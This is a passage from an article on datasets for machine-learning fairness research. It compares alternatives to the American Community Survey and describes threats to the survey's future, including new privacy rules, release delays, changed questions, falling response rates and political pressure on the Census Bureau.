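| Medical Expenditure Panel Survey | Use of health care, over 1,800 columns | Large samples; a measure of who needed care but went without |
| US mortgage applications | Real lending decisions, millions of records, race and sex | Credit scores; whether rejected applicants would have repaid |
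| Taiwanese credit card records | Whether 30,000 customers defaulted | People who were refused a card; race |
| Bank Account Fraud datasets | A realistic fraud task with very few positives | Real individuals; race |
| Dutch census of 2001 | Another country, 60,420 people, citizenship | Recent data; a real decision |

Health surveys are the closest substitute for the ACS because they also use designed samples. Health programs choose patients for extra support by predicting who will need care, but a model trained on past visits will underestimate the needs of people who couldn't afford to go. The supply of good health data is also uncertain. Under a proposal to shorten a major national health survey, as many as a quarter of wheelchair users and over a third of blind or deaf people could be classified as not disabled, according to advocates and researchers cited in PBS News' *How proposed cuts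 to this major national health survey could disadvantage Americans* (2026).

Lending data comes closest to recording a decision that matters to the people in it, but the label in mortgage files is the lender's decision. A model that predicted those decisions perfectly would reproduce any discrimination by the lenders, and so would a fairness test that treats the decisions as correct. Default records avoid this problem but cover only people whom a lender accepted.

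In fraud detection, the harm is clear, since a false alarm can stop an honest person from opening an account. The best-known public fraud dataset, which the company Feedzai released in 2022, contains artificial records generated from real applications. This protects the applicants' privacy, but researchers have to trust that the generator preserved the differences between groups.

The most obvious limit of the ACS, which Ding and colleagues acknowledge, is that it covers only the United States. Researchers could address this limit in part by building similar employment tasks from other countries' census records, many of which IPUMS also distributes. Income tasks are harder to build because many censuses don't ask about income. Racial categories also differ between countries, so a comparison may have to use sex, age or citizenship instead.

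Researchers testing a claim about methods in general would add three new sources by using a mortgage dataset, a health survey and the Dutch census, whereas four more ACS tasks would all draw on the same source. A claim about a particular decision needs records from the organization that makes the decision, which none of these datasets can replace.

### How secure is the survey?

The Commerce Department's new privacy rules don't affect files that are already public, including those for 2024, so the existing benchmark is unchanged. The Census Bureau expects to phase in the rules for the ACS by 2029. These details come from *Census Bureau outlines how the new disclosure avoidance policy will affect its data products*, a summary posted on a forum for data users.

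The release date for new individual records is less certain. The 2024 one-year PUMS came out 12 weeks after the main tables, according to the Census Bureau's *2024 Data Release Schedule*. The same interval would put the delayed 2025 file in late January 2027, but it could take longer because individual records are harder to protect than tables.

The files may also become less detailed. APDU, the data users' association, warns that the Bureau may have to replace exact ages with five- or ten-year groups in some of its data. If that happened in the PUMS, researchers could no longer select people aged 19 to 34 for ACSMobility, or people over 16 for ACSIncome.

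The 2025 survey also has new or modified questions on education, health insurance, work and who belongs to the household, according to *Census Bureau Sets Oct. 29 Release for 2025 American Community Survey* (2026). These changes could affect the labels of ACSPublicCoverage and ACSEmployment and an important feature of ACSIncome. A model trained on 2024 records might do worse on 2025 records only because the questions changed.

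The ACS response rate fell from 92% in 2018, the year that most ACS fairness studies use, to 81% in 2024. The share of households missing from the survey therefore more than doubled, and the weights can correct for this only to the extent that the missing households resemble those that answered.

Congress funds the survey one year at a time. The House of Representatives voted to end it in 2012, but it survived. Its broad support outside research may offer some protection. When the 2025 tables were late, The Census Project sent the Commerce Department a letter of protest whose signers included associations of home builders, counties and business economists.

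Schneider (2026) reports in *Trump appointees push out longtime Census Bureau leader* that political appointees removed the head of the ACS office in November 2026, after more than 35 years at the Bureau. An unnamed insider told Schneider that the delay over the privacy rules had caused friction between her and the appointees. The Bureau has also lost many experienced staff.

In September 2026, the administration proposed dropping race and ethnicity from the 2030 census form. Of the proposed changes, this may be the most serious for fairness research, even though the ACS could still ask about both. The Census Bureau adjusts the ACS's weights to match population estimates by race and Hispanic origin, and those estimates build on the census. Without new census counts by race and ethnicity, the Bureau would have to rely on older counts and other records, and errors in the weights for small racial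 groups could grow through the 2030s.
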